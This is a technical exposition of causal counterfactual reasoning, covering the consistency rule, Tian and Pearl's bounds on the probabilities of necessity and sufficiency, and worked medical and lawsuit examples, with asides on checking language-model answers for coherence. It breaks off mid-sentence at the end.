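Pearl's three-step procedure can wrongly give a coin that landed heads only a one-half chance of having landed heads. Galhotra and Halpern credit Sander Beckers with discovering that Pearl was wrong to extend the procedure to models with random mechanisms. The procedure loses the result of the toss because the evidence can only update the background variables U, which don't include the randomness of the toss. One solution is to include that randomness in U, which makes the mechanism deterministic. Another is to leave the mechanism random and change the procedure so that it keeps the observed result.

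### A model with real chance that keeps the rule

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, take the second approach. In their models, a person's background conditions may determine only the chance of recovery, with no hidden factor that determines the outcome. They evaluate counterfactuals by a rule called actualized refinement. A variable keeps its actual value if all its causes keep theirs under the supposition. Otherwise, the model draws a new value from the usual probabilities.

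A patient has a 70% chance of recovery with a medicine and a 50% chance without it. She takes it and recovers. The counterfactual answer with the medicine is certain recovery, because nothing has changed. Without the medicine, it is a 50% chance of recovery, because there is no actual outcome to keep. The consistency rule therefore holds in every case, even though the mechanism involves chance. The procedure also agrees with the usual judgement that Morgenbesser's coin would still have landed heads if the bet had been placed, because betting changes none of the causes of the toss.

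Before anyone takes the medicine or recovers, the two potential outcomes of such a patient are independent. She would recover in both conditions with probability 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. If 100 people all had her chances, and each took the medicine with probability 0.4, the expected numbers would be:

| Response type | Takers | Non-takers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 14 | 21 | 35 |
| Helped | 14 | 21 | 35 |
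| Harmed | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Never | 6 | 9 | 15 |

Of the 30 non-takers who stay ill, 21 (70%) would have recovered with the medicine, the same as the recovery rate among takers. We can't tell from their staying ill how these patients would have done with the medicine, because they all have the same background conditions and their outcomes otherwise depend on luck.

A deterministic model in which 14 takers are *always*, 14 are *helped*, and so on through the table gives the same answer to every question about X, Y_x and Y_x'. Watson and Beckers prove that a deterministic model can replace any of their models in this way. It has one background condition for each of the eight cells, with the same probability that the cell has in the original model. Conversely, every deterministic model is a chancy one in which each chance is 0 or 1. So when X and Y have two values each and no further assumptions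 apply, both kinds of model allow the same joint distributions over X, Y_x and Y_x', namely any eight non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

Any limit that follows from the eight cells alone, including the general bounds of Tian and Pearl, is the same whether or not recovery depends partly on chance. The answer of 0.10 therefore still contradicts the original figures for the hundred people, and a tester can say so without deciding whether the world is deterministic.

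Chance does matter once we add assumptions about the mechanism. In the table above, the medicine raises everyone's chance of recovery from 50% to 70%, yet 15 people in 100 are *harmed*, meaning that by chance they would recover without the medicine but not with it. Ruling out such cases would require every set of background conditions to make recovery either certain with the medicine or impossible without it. Watson and Beckers suggest assuming only that the medicine never lowers anyone's chance of recovery.

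One example combines a trial, in which 49% of patients would recover with a treatment and 21% without it, with invented records for the same population. With no assumption about the mechanism, the share of patients harmed by the treatment could be anything from 0 to 16%. If the treatment can't harm anyone, the share is 0. If it can't lower anyone's chance of recovery, the share is at most 11.5%. A cautious doctor who will use the treatment only if a patient is more than three times as likely to be helped as harmed needs the harmed share to be below 14%. The weaker assumption, that the treatment can't lower anyone's chance of recovery, is therefore enough to justify treatment, and no one has to believe that the treatment works with certainty.

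Watson and Beckers also consider the assumption that background conditions never make anything nearly certain. They test it on a model fitted to data on education and income, with age removed so that it becomes a hidden cause of both. They ask how likely it is that a person who has no bachelor's degree and earns less than $50,000 would have earned more with a degree. The assumption narrows the range of possible answers from a width of 0.190 to 0.034. But this result uses the true limit on certainty, which they know because they built the model. They warn that this limit is optimistic for real data, where other hidden causes could bring people's chances closer to 0 or 1.

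A tester should be careful with answers about luck. Suppose a language model answers that a medicine raises everyone's chance of recovery from 50% to 70% and harms no one. On Watson and Beckers's account, this is a contradiction, because each patient's luck with the medicine is independent of their luck without it, so some people would be harmed. But the overall rates of 70% and 50% are compatible with no one being harmed, so the answers are coherent if "chance" only describes what we don't know about each patient. Treating this kind of mismatch as proof of incoherence would therefore rely heavily on the words "as a matter of luck" in the question.

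### Counterfactuals inside counterfactuals

The consistency rule can also seem to fail when every version of the treatment is clear and nothing happens by chance. Suppose a patient gets a prescription (Z), takes the medicine because of it (X), and recovers because of the medicine (Y). Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The equations are Z = 1, X = Z and Y = X, so all three variables equal 1.

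The sentence "If she took the medicine, then if she had no prescription, she would recover" seems true, since the medicine works with or without a prescription. She did take the medicine, so by modus ponens, if she had had no prescription, she would have recovered. But that's false, because without a prescription she wouldn't have taken the medicine.

The equations show where the argument goes wrong:

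| Supposition | Z | X | Y | Does she recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Z = 1 | X = Z | Y = X | Yes |
| She takes the medicine | Z = 1 | X = 1 | Y = X | Yes |
| She has no prescription | Z = 0 | X = Z | Y = X | No |
| She takes the medicine and has no prescription | Z = 0 | X = 1 | Y = X | Yes |

The first two rows have the same outcome, as the consistency rule requires. Making her take the medicine when she already takes it changes none of the values, but it replaces the equation X = Z with X = 1. This replacement changes the answer when we also suppose that she has no prescription, because she then stops taking the medicine under X = Z but continues under X = 1.

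Briggs's example of the captain and the soldier has the same structure. In 2012, Briggs extended the theory of causal models to sentences of this kind and accepted that modus ponens fails for some of them. Stalnaker and Lewis would disagree, because on their accounts the closest world in which the patient takes the medicine is the actual world, where her taking it still depends on the prescription. The long sentence is then false, like its second half, so modus ponens does not fail here.

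The two theories agree about plain outcomes and disagree about nested counterfactuals. The long sentence sounds true in ordinary English, which favours Briggs, but this may be because we hear it as a single supposition, "if she took the medicine and had no prescription". If so, it contains no nested counterfactual, and modus ponens doesn't apply to it. The formal language that Galhotra and Halpern use avoids the problem in much the same way. It lets us set several variables at once, but what follows the supposition can only state the values of variables and can't contain another supposition.

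Composition, the more general law behind the consistency rule, still applies. It lets us add a setting of X to the supposition that she has no prescription, as long as we use the value X would have under that supposition (0) rather than its actual value (1). So "Would she recover with no prescription?" and "Would she recover with no prescription and no medicine?" must have the same answer, which here is no.

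The distinction is easy to miss when writing test questions. Suppose a tester tells a language model that a patient took a medicine and asks whether she would have recovered without the prescription. The correct answer is no. The tester then asks the same question but supposes that a law had made her take the medicine, whether or not she had a prescription. The correct answer is now yes. These answers are consistent because the first question only states that she took the medicine, so her taking it still depends on the prescription, while under the law she would take it either way. The tester might still count them as a contradiction, thinking that the law adds nothing because she took the medicine anyway.

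The rule still applies within a group of people defined by a counterfactual. For example, it holds for each *helped* person individually, so every *helped* person who takes the medicine recovers.

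## An identity that joins all three kinds of answer

The consistency rule determines how the 40 takers would fare if everyone took the medicine, but not how the 60 non-takers would. If we also know how many of the 100 would recover in that case, we can subtract the takers who would recover to find how many non-takers would. This subtraction uses an equation that contains an observational, an interventional and a counterfactual answer.

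### Deriving the identity

Everyone is either a taker or a non-taker, so by the law of total probability:

P(y_x) = P(y_x, x) + P(y_x, x')

By the consistency rule, P(y_x, x) equals P(x,y). We keep the non-takers' term and write it as a rate multiplied by the size of the group:

P(y_x) = P(x,y) + P(y_x | x')P(x')

The left side is interventional, and P(x,y) and P(x') are observational. P(y_x | x') is counterfactual because it is the probability that someone who did not take the medicine would have recovered with it. In the example, 28 takers recover and 36 non-takers would have recovered with the medicine (24 *always* and 12 *helped*), for a total of 64.

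The derivation uses no causal assumption beyond the consistency rule, so the identity holds whatever people's reasons for taking the medicine, even if confounding is severe and the medicine harms some of them. But all the answers must concern the same treatment and the same people, so the identity can't combine results from a trial on hospital patients with records from the general population.

Exchanging the roles of x and x' gives a matching equation for a world without the medicine:

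P(y_x') = P(x',y) + P(y_x' | x)P(x)

### Solving for the counterfactual

Rearranging the two equations gives the counterfactual answers:

P(y_x | x') = [P(y_x) − P(x,y)] / P(x') = (0.64 − 0.28) / 0.60 = 0.60

P(y_x' | x) = [P(y_x') − P(x',y)] / P(x) = (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.30

70% of takers recover, but only 30% would have recovered without the medicine. Statisticians call this difference of 40 percentage points the effect of treatment on the treated. For non-takers, the medicine would raise recovery from 50% to 60%, or 10 points. A trial would measure only the average effect over everyone, 22 points.

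*Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) describes two people who need this kind of answer. A patient who agreed to a painful dose of serum wonders what his chances would have been with a lower dose. A policy maker who may close a job-training programme wants to know what its trainees would have earned without it. Neither can rely on a population average, because people who need the serum or enrol in the programme differ from everyone else.

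Such questions can seem impossible to answer by experiment. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives as an example the percentage of deaths among treated people that would have been avoided without the treatment. If each person is either treated or untreated, a trial and good records give the death rate that the treated group would have had without treatment. They don't give the number of treated people who died but would have lived without treatment, because some of the survivors might have died without it.

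A formula in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) gives the effect on the treated even more directly:

effect on the treated = [P(y) − P(y_x')] / P(x) = (0.58 − 0.42) / 0.40 = 0.40

Withdrawing the medicine would change nothing for non-takers. Recoveries would fall from 58 to 42, and all 16 lost recoveries would be among the 40 takers. The trial therefore only needs a group from which researchers withhold the medicine.

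The counterfactual answer can favor a different treatment from the one that looks better in the records. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a physician who gives treatment 0 to the oldest 20% of patients and treatment 1 to the rest. In one version of their model, 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 recover and none of those on treatment 0 do. But if everyone got the same treatment, 40% would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1. By the identity, 0.40/0.80, or 50%, of the patients who got treatment 1 would have recovered on treatment 0. None of the older patients would have recovered on either treatment.

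### Answers that break the identity

To use the identity as a check, a tester needs four answers: how many people take the medicine, how many of them recover, how many people in total would recover if everyone took it, and how many of those who don't take it now would recover if they did. The table shows four sets of answers that a language model might give, with the total that the identity implies for each.

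| Take it | Takers who recover | All who would recover with it | Non-takers who would recover with it | Implied total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 | Coherent |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.664 | Contradiction |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.58 | Contradiction |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Coherent, but wrong in the example |

The second row reuses the whole population's rate as the rate for non-takers, which is an easy mistake to make. P(y_x) is a weighted average of the takers' and non-takers' rates with the medicine, so it can't be 0.64 if those rates are 0.70 and 0.64. A tester can spot this without knowing how many people take the medicine, because if takers do better with it than the whole population would, non-takers must do worse.

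In the third row, the model assigns non-takers the recovery rate they already have without the medicine. That would be right if the medicine had no average effect on them, but then 58 people would recover, not 64.

The two equations are the only restrictions on answers of this kind. The share of people who take the medicine, the two recovery rates in the records and the two counterfactual rates can each be anything from 0 to 1, because the records don't show how takers would have fared without the medicine or how non-takers would have fared with it. Those five numbers determine P(y_x) and P(y_x').

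When one of the groups is small, comparing totals is safer than solving for the counterfactual. If only 5% of people go without the medicine, a rounding error of one percentage point in P(y_x) changes the solved value of P(y_x | x') by 20 points.

### What remains if nobody asks for the counterfactual

Suppose the tester has the observational and interventional answers but hasn't asked about the non-takers. Their rate with the medicine must still lie between 0 and 1. Putting those two extremes into the identity gives:

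P(x,y) ≤ P(y_x) ≤ P(x,y) + P(x')

The right side equals 1 − P(x,y'), since the only people it leaves out are takers who stay ill. Tian and Pearl therefore write the limits as:

P(x,y) ≤ P(y_x) ≤ 1 − P(x,y')

In the example, P(y_x) must be between 0.28 and 0.88 and, by the same reasoning, P(y_x') between 0.30 and 0.70. These limits are sharp because any value between them corresponds to some possible rate for the people whose treatment would change.

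If a language model answers that 40% of people take the medicine, that 70% of those recover, and that 25% of everyone would recover if all took it, its answers are contradictory, because the recovery rate among non-takers, had they taken it, would have to be −5%. The limits can also bound a number that nobody has stated. In the earlier example of a drug and survival, 74% of takers survive, but only 25% of all patients would survive if everyone took the drug, so no more than about 34% of patients can be taking it.

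The check is weak for rare treatments because the gap between the limits is P(x'), the share of people who don't get the treatment. If 2% of people take a medicine, the limits on the probability of the outcome if everyone took it are 98 percentage points apart.

Records alone also can't show whether a treatment helps on average, because the range of possible average effects always includes zero. The range is always exactly 1 wide. In the example, the difference between P(y_x) and P(y_x') could be anything from −0.42 to 0.58. Economists call this kind of reasoning partial identification. Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, credits Charles Manski and others with unifying and popularising it from the late 1980s. Manski argues for it on the grounds that stronger assumptions give narrower answers but make them less credible.

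### Three or more treatments

Suppose the medicine comes in two doses. Forty people take the full dose, of whom 28 recover, 20 take half a dose, and 40 take nothing. As before, 64 would recover if everyone took the full dose. Let a be the recovery rate that the half-dose group would have on the full dose, and b the rate that the untreated group would have. The identity becomes:

0.64 = 0.28 + 0.20a + 0.40b

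This is one equation with two unknowns, so it fixes the total at 36 recoveries but not how many come from each group. The half-dose group has 20 members and could account for 0 to 20 of the recoveries, so a could be anything from 0 to 1. The untreated group must account for the remaining 16 to 36, so b is between 0.40 and 0.90.

Shu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, give formulas that include this case. If x is the full dose and x″ is any other treatment, the share of people who have x″ but would recover with x is:

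- at least P(y_x) − P(x,y) − [1 − P(x) − P(x″)], or 0 if that is negative
- at most P(y_x) − P(x,y), or P(x″) if that is smaller

The term in square brackets is the share of people on neither treatment. With only two treatments it is zero, so the two limits are equal and give the identity again. Shu and colleagues proved that their formulas are valid and checked by computer that they are sharp for three and four values. Shu and Li proved that the formulas are sharp for any number of values in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026).

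A tester can still get an exact check by grouping people. Of the 60 who don't take the full dose, 36 would recover with it, so the combined group's recovery rate on the full dose must be 0.60. Grouping doesn't help determine how full-dose takers would have fared with no medicine, because withdrawing the medicine would also change the half-dose group's outcomes, and a trial would show only the combined result.

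*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) accordingly calls the two-valued solution an "algebraic trick" and turns to further causal assumptions for other cases. One common assumption is that researchers have measured every factor Z that influences both the treatment people choose and their recovery. Shpitser and Pearl show that the counterfactual is then:

P(y_x | x') = Σ_z P(y | x, z)P(z | x')

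This takes the recovery rate of people on x at each value of Z, then averages those rates, weighting each by the share of people on x' who have that value of Z. If Z were age, we would take the recovery rate at each age among people on a full dose and weight it by the share of people on half a dose who are that age. The result relies on the assumption that nothing else, such as how ill people were, affects both dose and recovery.

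Some ordinary policy questions depend on these counterfactuals. Raising everyone's dose by one step differs from giving everyone the same dose, because each person's new dose depends on their old one. To predict the result, we need to know how people at each current dose would respond to the next dose up. Shpitser and Pearl point out that a trial of fixed doses may not be enough, since patients who start at a low level may react differently to an increase.

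### Recording a choice and then randomising

An ordinary trial assigns treatments at random and doesn't record what each person would have chosen. Researchers can record this by asking before they randomise. Suppose they ask each of the hundred people whether they would take the medicine, then flip a coin to decide who gets it. About 30 of the 60 who say they wouldn't take it are given it, and about 18 of those recover. This measures P(y_x | x') = 0.60 directly. This method works just as well with three or more doses.

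The design can also test whether the consistency rule holds in practice. People who intend to take the medicine and are assigned it should recover at the 70% rate found in the records. If 85% of them recover, the trial may be using a different version of the treatment, or people may not do what they say they would.

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) uses an invented casino to show the value of recorded choices. In a "bandit" problem, a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines while learning how often each pays. In this casino, drunkenness and blinking lights determine which of two machines a gambler is drawn to, and the machines pay less to gamblers who follow that inclination. Gamblers who choose for themselves win 15% of the time. State inspectors assign players to machines at random and find that both machines pay 30% of the time, the legal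 minimum.

Half the gamblers are drawn to each machine, so the identity gives the winning rate of those who intend to play machine 1 but switch:

(0.30 − 0.50 × 0.15) / 0.50 = 0.45

Switching machines would triple the gamblers' chances of winning, but neither the casino's records nor the inspectors' trial shows any difference between the machines. In a second version of the game, machine 1 looks better in the records and machine 2 looks better in a trial, but every gambler should still switch.

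| Game | Gambler intends to play | Wins on machine 1 | Wins on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Machine 1 | 15% | 45% |
| First | Machine 2 | 45% | 15% |
| First | Either, assigned at random | 30% | 30% |
| Second | Machine 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Second | Machine 2 | 30% | 15% |
| Second | Either, assigned at random | 35% | 37.5% |

Bareinboim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each game, with 1,000 plays in each simulation. They measured regret, the expected winnings a player loses compared with someone who knows about the drunkenness and the lights. A standard learning algorithm that ignored intentions had an average regret of 150 in the first game and 84 in the second. When the algorithm learned separately for each intention, regret fell to 11 and 13. A third version started with the winning rates for following an intention, which the consistency rule let it take from the records,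 and also favoured whichever choice looked better. Its regret was 0.9 and 5.

In these simulations, the algorithm always knows the gambler's true intention. Real patients may be undecided, or change their minds because someone asked. *Counterfactual Randomization* (Forney and Bareinboim, 2019) nevertheless proposes a design of this kind that researchers could add to clinical trials, including past ones, to find effects specific to particular patients and practitioners.

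### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Sampling a counterfactual distribution means measuring all of its variables together in individuals drawn at random. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, work out when this is possible. They assume that an individual can go through each causal process only once. For example, a patient's body responds either to the medicine or to its absence, and even an antidote wouldn't restore the patient to exactly the same state.

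One rule is that an experiment can sample a distribution if none of the distribution's variables, and none of the causes that matter to it, have to occur under two different conditions at once. The rule assumes that researchers can intervene separately on each direct effect of one variable on another. Under this rule, an experiment can sample a person's intended treatment together with their outcome under an assigned treatment, because the intention comes before the assignment and the outcome occurs only once.

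More surprisingly, some combinations of conflicting suppositions also pass. Suppose a college uses one program to decide on admission and another for scholarships, and each infers an applicant's race only from the name on the CV. The college can send the same CV to the two programs under names that suggest different races. It then sees the admission decision for the applicant under one apparent race and the scholarship decision for the same applicant under another.

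Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated 1,000 pairs of programs trained to meet a fairness standard based on ordinary interventions. Nearly half still discriminated by more than 5 percentage points on a measure that combines the two decisions. Programs trained on that measure nearly always met the standard.

In another example, a social media user wants to stay within a daily time limit and can log in by phone or computer. She succeeds 65% of the time by following her inclination and 70% by choosing at random. Taking her inclination into account before choosing raises her success rate to 75%. If she also logs in on a random device first to see which advertisements appear, she can reach 80%.

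The rule also accounts for the fundamental problem of causal inference: to show a patient's outcomes both with and without the medicine, the same process would have to happen twice. It also rules out sampling PN and PS, which condition on the outcome that in fact occurred as well as on the treatment. (A program is easier to study than a patient in this respect, since someone can usually run it twice on the same input.)

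*Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that indirect calculation can't overcome this limit in general. If no experiment could sample a counterfactual distribution even in principle, then no combination of records, trials and recorded choices determines it exactly without added assumptions about how the outcome responds to treatment. Recorded choices can still narrow the possible range when there are three or more treatments. With two, they add nothing in principle to good records and a trial, because the identity already gives the quantities they would measure. For the 30 people who went without the medicine and stayed ill, all this information can only put bounds on the number who would have recovered with it.

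## Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency: relations that need no assumptions

The share of those 30 people who would have recovered with the medicine is called the probability of sufficiency. Pearl defined it in 1999 along with two related quantities, and a year later Tian and Pearl worked out how much records and a trial can show about all three.

- PN, the probability of necessity, is P(y'_x' | x, y). Among people who took the medicine and recovered, it is the share who would have stayed ill without it. Of the 28 takers who recovered, 18 are *helped*, so PN is 18/28, or 0.643.
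- PS, the probability of sufficiency, is P(y_x | x', y'). Among people who went without the medicine and stayed ill, it is the share who would have recovered with it. Here it is 12/30, or 0.40.
- PNS, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, is P(y_x, y'_x'). It is the share of all people who would recover with the medicine and not without it. Thirty of the hundred are *helped*, so PNS is 0.30.

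*Estimating Individualized Causes of Effects by Leveraging Population Data* (Mueller, 2021) gives the example of going to the beach during the Covid-19 pandemic. PN concerns whether someone who went and fell ill would have stayed well at home. PS concerns whether someone who stayed at home and remained well would have fallen ill if they had gone.

A cause can have a high PN and a low PS. When a struck match starts a fire, the fire needed both the match and the oxygen in the room, so each has a PN of 1. The match also has a high PS, because rooms nearly always contain oxygen and striking a match in one without a fire will probably start one. Oxygen has a low PS. Adding it to a room that has none will probably not start a fire, because someone is unlikely to be striking a match there. Tian and Pearl suggest that this difference in PS is why we explain the fire by the match rather than the oxygen.

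Lawsuits are mostly about PN. In 2014, more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court considered both whether Lipitor can cause diabetes and whether it had done so in two women's cases. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, point out that the second question is odd because everyone already knows that the woman took the drug and developed diabetes, so no unknown event is left to assign a probability to. PN is instead the probability of a hypothetical event, that she would have stayed healthy without the drug.

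### What changes PN and what changes PS

Pearl proved that PN and PS respond to different features of a situation. Suppose a clinic loses a random half of its recovery records, and the outcome is a recorded recovery. About 14 takers then have a recorded recovery, and 9 of them are *helped*, so PN is still 0.643. But PS falls to 0.13, because about 45 non-takers now have no recorded recovery (the 30 who stayed ill and 15 whose records the clinic lost), and only about 6 of them would have had one with the medicine.

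Suppose instead that the clinic loses nothing but gives half the people, chosen at random, a second treatment that cures everyone who gets it. PS stays at 0.40, because the non-takers who are still ill didn't get the second treatment and have the same mix of types as before. PN falls to 9/34, or 0.26, because many of the takers who recover would have recovered anyway.

PN and PS also swap when we replace the cause and the effect with their opposites. If going without the medicine is the "cause" and staying ill is the "effect", the PS is the chance that someone who took the medicine and recovered would have stayed ill without it, which is also the PN of the medicine. A tester can therefore ask for the same number with either "Did she need the medicine to recover?" or "Would going without it have been enough to keep her ill?"

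### The equation that connects them

Tian and Pearl's first lemma is:

PNS = P(x,y)PN + P(x',y')PS

The proof has three steps.

1. Everyone either takes the medicine or doesn't, so we can split the *helped* people into two groups: P(y_x, y'_x') = P(y_x, y'_x', x) + P(y_x, y'_x', x').
2. The consistency rule now enters, once for each group. For takers, "would recover with the medicine" is the same as "recovers", so the first term equals P(x, y, y'_x'). For non-takers, "would stay ill without the medicine" is the same as "stays ill", so the second term equals P(x', y', y_x).
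3. By the definition of conditional probability, the first term is P(x,y) multiplied by P(y'_x' | x, y), which is PN. The second is P(x',y') multiplied by P(y_x | x', y'), which is PS.

In the example, the lemma gives 0.28 × 18/28 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30. The 30 *helped* people are 18 takers, who all recovered, and 12 non-takers, who all stayed ill. Without the consistency rule, some *helped* takers could have stayed ill, and neither PN nor PS would count them.

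The lemma holds whatever people's reasons for taking the medicine and whether or not it harms anyone. It gives an exact check on five answers, two from records and three counterfactual. A cruder check doesn't need the records: the weights P(x,y) and P(x',y') add up to at most 1, so PNS can't exceed the larger of PN and PS. If a language model puts PN at 0.64, PS at 0.40 and PNS at 0.70, the three answers can't all be true of any population.

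PN and PS describe different people, so their product isn't the chance of anything in particular. The name "necessity and sufficiency" may tempt people to multiply them, but in the example this gives 0.257, which is the wrong value for the probability of necessity and sufficiency.

### Counting takers to find the limits on PN

Records and a trial together limit PN but don't determine it. Of the 40 takers in the records, 28 recovered and 12 stayed ill. The trial's total for recovery without the medicine is 42. As before, subtracting the 30 non-takers who recovered leaves 12 takers who would recover without it.

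We therefore know how many takers recover with the medicine and how many would recover without it, but not how many are in both groups. Let a be the number who are, the *always* takers. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| Takers | Would recover without it | Would stay ill without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover with it | a (*always*) | 28 − a (*helped*) | 28 |
| Stay ill with it | 12 − a (*harmed*) | a (*never*) | 12 |
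| Total | 12 | 28 | 40 |

No cell can be negative, so a must be between 0 and 12. The number of *helped* takers is then between 16 and 28, so PN is between 16/28 and 28/28, or 0.571 and 1. In the full table a is 10, but you could not learn that from any trial or set of records.

The same argument works for any figures. The takers who would recover without the medicine make up P(y_x') − P(x',y) of the population. The *always* takers can't outnumber them, so the *helped* takers are at least:

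P(x,y) − [P(y_x') − P(x',y)] = P(y) − P(y_x')

Dividing by P(x,y) gives the lower limit on PN. For the upper limit, we make the *always* takers as few as possible. As many as we can of the takers who would recover without the medicine must then be *harmed*, but there can't be more *harmed* takers than takers who stayed ill. The *always* takers are therefore at least P(y_x') − P(x',y) − P(x,y'), and the *helped* takers are at most:

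P(x,y) − [P(y_x') − P(x',y) − P(x,y')] = P(y'_x') − P(x',y')

In the example this is 0.28, so every taker who recovered could be *helped*. If the trial had shown 52 recoveries without the medicine instead of 42, 22 takers would recover without it. At most 12 of them could be *harmed*, so at least 10 would be *always*, and PN could be no higher than 18/28.

*Causal Inference in Statistics*, by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, points out that the distance between the two limits, before we cut them off at 0 and 1, is always P(y'|x)/P(y|x). This is the number of takers who stay ill for each one who recovers, here 12/28. The range for PN is therefore narrow when the outcome is common among takers. If 90% of them recovered, the range would be at most 0.11 wide. But if y is a rare side effect, the limits before cutting off are more than 1 apart, so at most one of them can narrow the range.

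### The limits on PS and PNS

Exchanging x with x' and y with y' in the limits for PN gives the limits for PS. In the example, the argument against an answer of 0.10 showed that at least 6 of the 30 non-takers who stayed ill must be *helped*. All 30 could be, so PS is between 6/30 and 1.

Takers and non-takers are different people, so we can fill in their cells separately. The smallest possible number of *helped* people is therefore 16 + 6, or 22, and the largest is 28 + 30, or 58.

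| Quantity | Lower limit: the largest of | Upper limit: the smallest of | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PN | 0; [P(y) − P(y_x')] / P(x,y) | 1; [P(y'_x') − P(x',y')] / P(x,y) | 0.571 to 1 |
| PS | 0; [P(y_x) − P(y)] / P(x',y') | 1; [P(y_x) − P(x,y)] / P(x',y') | 0.20 to 1 |

The lower limit on PNS is the largest of four expressions, and the upper limit is the smallest of four others:

| For the lower limit on PNS | In the example | For the upper limit on PNS | In the example |
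|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | P(x,y) + P(x',y') | 0.58 |
| P(y) − P(y_x') | 0.16 | P(y_x) | 0.64 |
| P(y_x) − P(y) | 0.06 | P(y'_x') | 0.58 |
| P(y_x) − P(y_x') | 0.22 | P(y_x) − P(y_x') + P(x,y') + P(x',y) | 0.64 |

The four expressions in each PNS limit follow from the lemma. The lower limits on the *helped* takers and the *helped* non-takers are each the larger of two expressions. Adding one expression from each pair gives four possible sums, and the largest is the lower limit on PNS. Each group's upper limit is the smaller of two expressions, so the upper limit on PNS is the smallest of the four sums they give.

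All these limits are sharp. Tian and Pearl found them with a computer program for linear optimisation, and Shu and Li credit Ang Li and Pearl with the later analytical proofs. If the medicine couldn't harm anyone, all three quantities would equal their lower limits.

PN and PS can take any pair of values within their own limits, so a person can revise one without revising the other. When the records and the trial are fixed, the two values determine all eight cells of the table and PNS.

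### Why this takes both a trial and records

Neither source alone gives any information about PN or PS. We know from the records that 28 takers recovered, but all or none of them might have recovered without the medicine. We know from a trial that the medicine raises recovery from 42% to 64%, but not which people would have chosen to take it. So the takers who recover could all be *helped*, or they could all be *always*, with the *helped* people elsewhere in the population.

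| Source | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.58 |
| Trial only | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Both | 0.571 to 1 | 0.20 to 1 | 0.22 to 0.58 |

Records alone put an upper limit on PNS. As Maringgele explains, only people who took the medicine and recovered, or who went without it and stayed ill, could be *helped*. The 42 others either took it and stayed ill or recovered without it, so they can't be *helped*. In this example the trial happens to give the same upper limit, so adding the records doesn't narrow the range for PNS.

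In other cases the records change the picture completely. Mueller and Pearl (2021), in *Personalized Decision Making*, describe a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. Perhaps the drug does nothing. Or perhaps it saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, but a survey of patients who choose for themselves might. If everyone in the survey survives, both those who take the drug and those who avoid it, then the 10% who would die with the drug must all have avoided it, and the 10% who would die without it must all have taken it. The drug therefore saves 10% of patients and would kill another 10%. If instead everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who avoided it survived, the drug can't have saved anyone. (For this to be compatible with the trial, exactly 10% of patients must have chosen it.)

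Their second example has less extreme figures. In a trial, a drug raises survival from 21% to 49% among both men and women. In a survey, 70% of each sex take the drug. Among the men surveyed, 70% of takers and 70% of non-takers survive. Among the women, 27% of takers survive, compared with 70% of non-takers.

Per 1,000 men, 490 takers and 210 non-takers survive. The trial shows that 490 men would survive if all 1,000 took the drug. The surviving takers already account for all 490, so no non-taker would survive on the drug, and it would kill the 210 (21% of men) who survive without it. Likewise, 210 men would survive if no one took the drug. The surviving non-takers already account for all 210, so the drug saves all 490 surviving takers (49% of men), who would have died without it.

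Of every 1,000 women, 189 take the drug and survive, and 489 would survive if all 1,000 took it. The difference of 300 equals the number of non-takers, so every non-taker would survive with the drug. No taker would survive without it, for the same reason as among the men. The drug would therefore save the 189 takers who survived and the 90 non-takers who died, about 28% of women, and kill none. A doctor who saw only the trial would have no reason to treat the sexes differently.

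Such differences could affect who gets a scarce treatment. In a hypothetical example from Mueller, a vaccine would save a larger share of younger people than of people aged 60 or over. With suitable records, PNS is between 0.40 and 0.55 for the younger group and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the older one. The average effects alone would seem to favour vaccinating the older group first, because the vaccine raises survival by 20 percentage points in that group and by 10 points among younger people.

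Confounding, usually a nuisance, makes the records useful here. Shu and Li note that if people's choices were unrelated to their response types, the records would tell us nothing about those types beyond what the trial does. Mueller and Pearl suggest that people's whims and desires often reflect something about how they will respond.

### A lawsuit over a drug

Tian and Pearl apply the limits to an invented lawsuit. Mr A took a drug to relieve a symptom of his disease and died. The plaintiff sues the manufacturer, which cites a trial showing that the drug raises the death rate only slightly. The plaintiff replies that the trial describes patients in general, whereas Mr A chose the drug himself and died while using it. The plaintiff then offers a survey of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug.

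| | Trial, given the drug | Trial, not given it | Survey, users | Survey, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survived | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

In this example y is death, so PN is the probability that a user who died would have survived without the drug. PN is 1, although both studies seem at first to favour the manufacturer. In the trial, only 2 of the 16 deaths in the treated arm (12.5%) are in excess of those in the untreated arm. In the survey, users die at one-fourteenth the rate of non-users.

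The untreated arm of the trial had 14 deaths per 1,000, so 28 of the 2,000 people in the survey would die if no one took the drug. The 28 non-users who died in the survey account for all of these deaths. So none of the 1,000 users would have died without the drug, and the two who did die, including anyone in Mr A's position, would have survived without it.

The formula gives the same answer:

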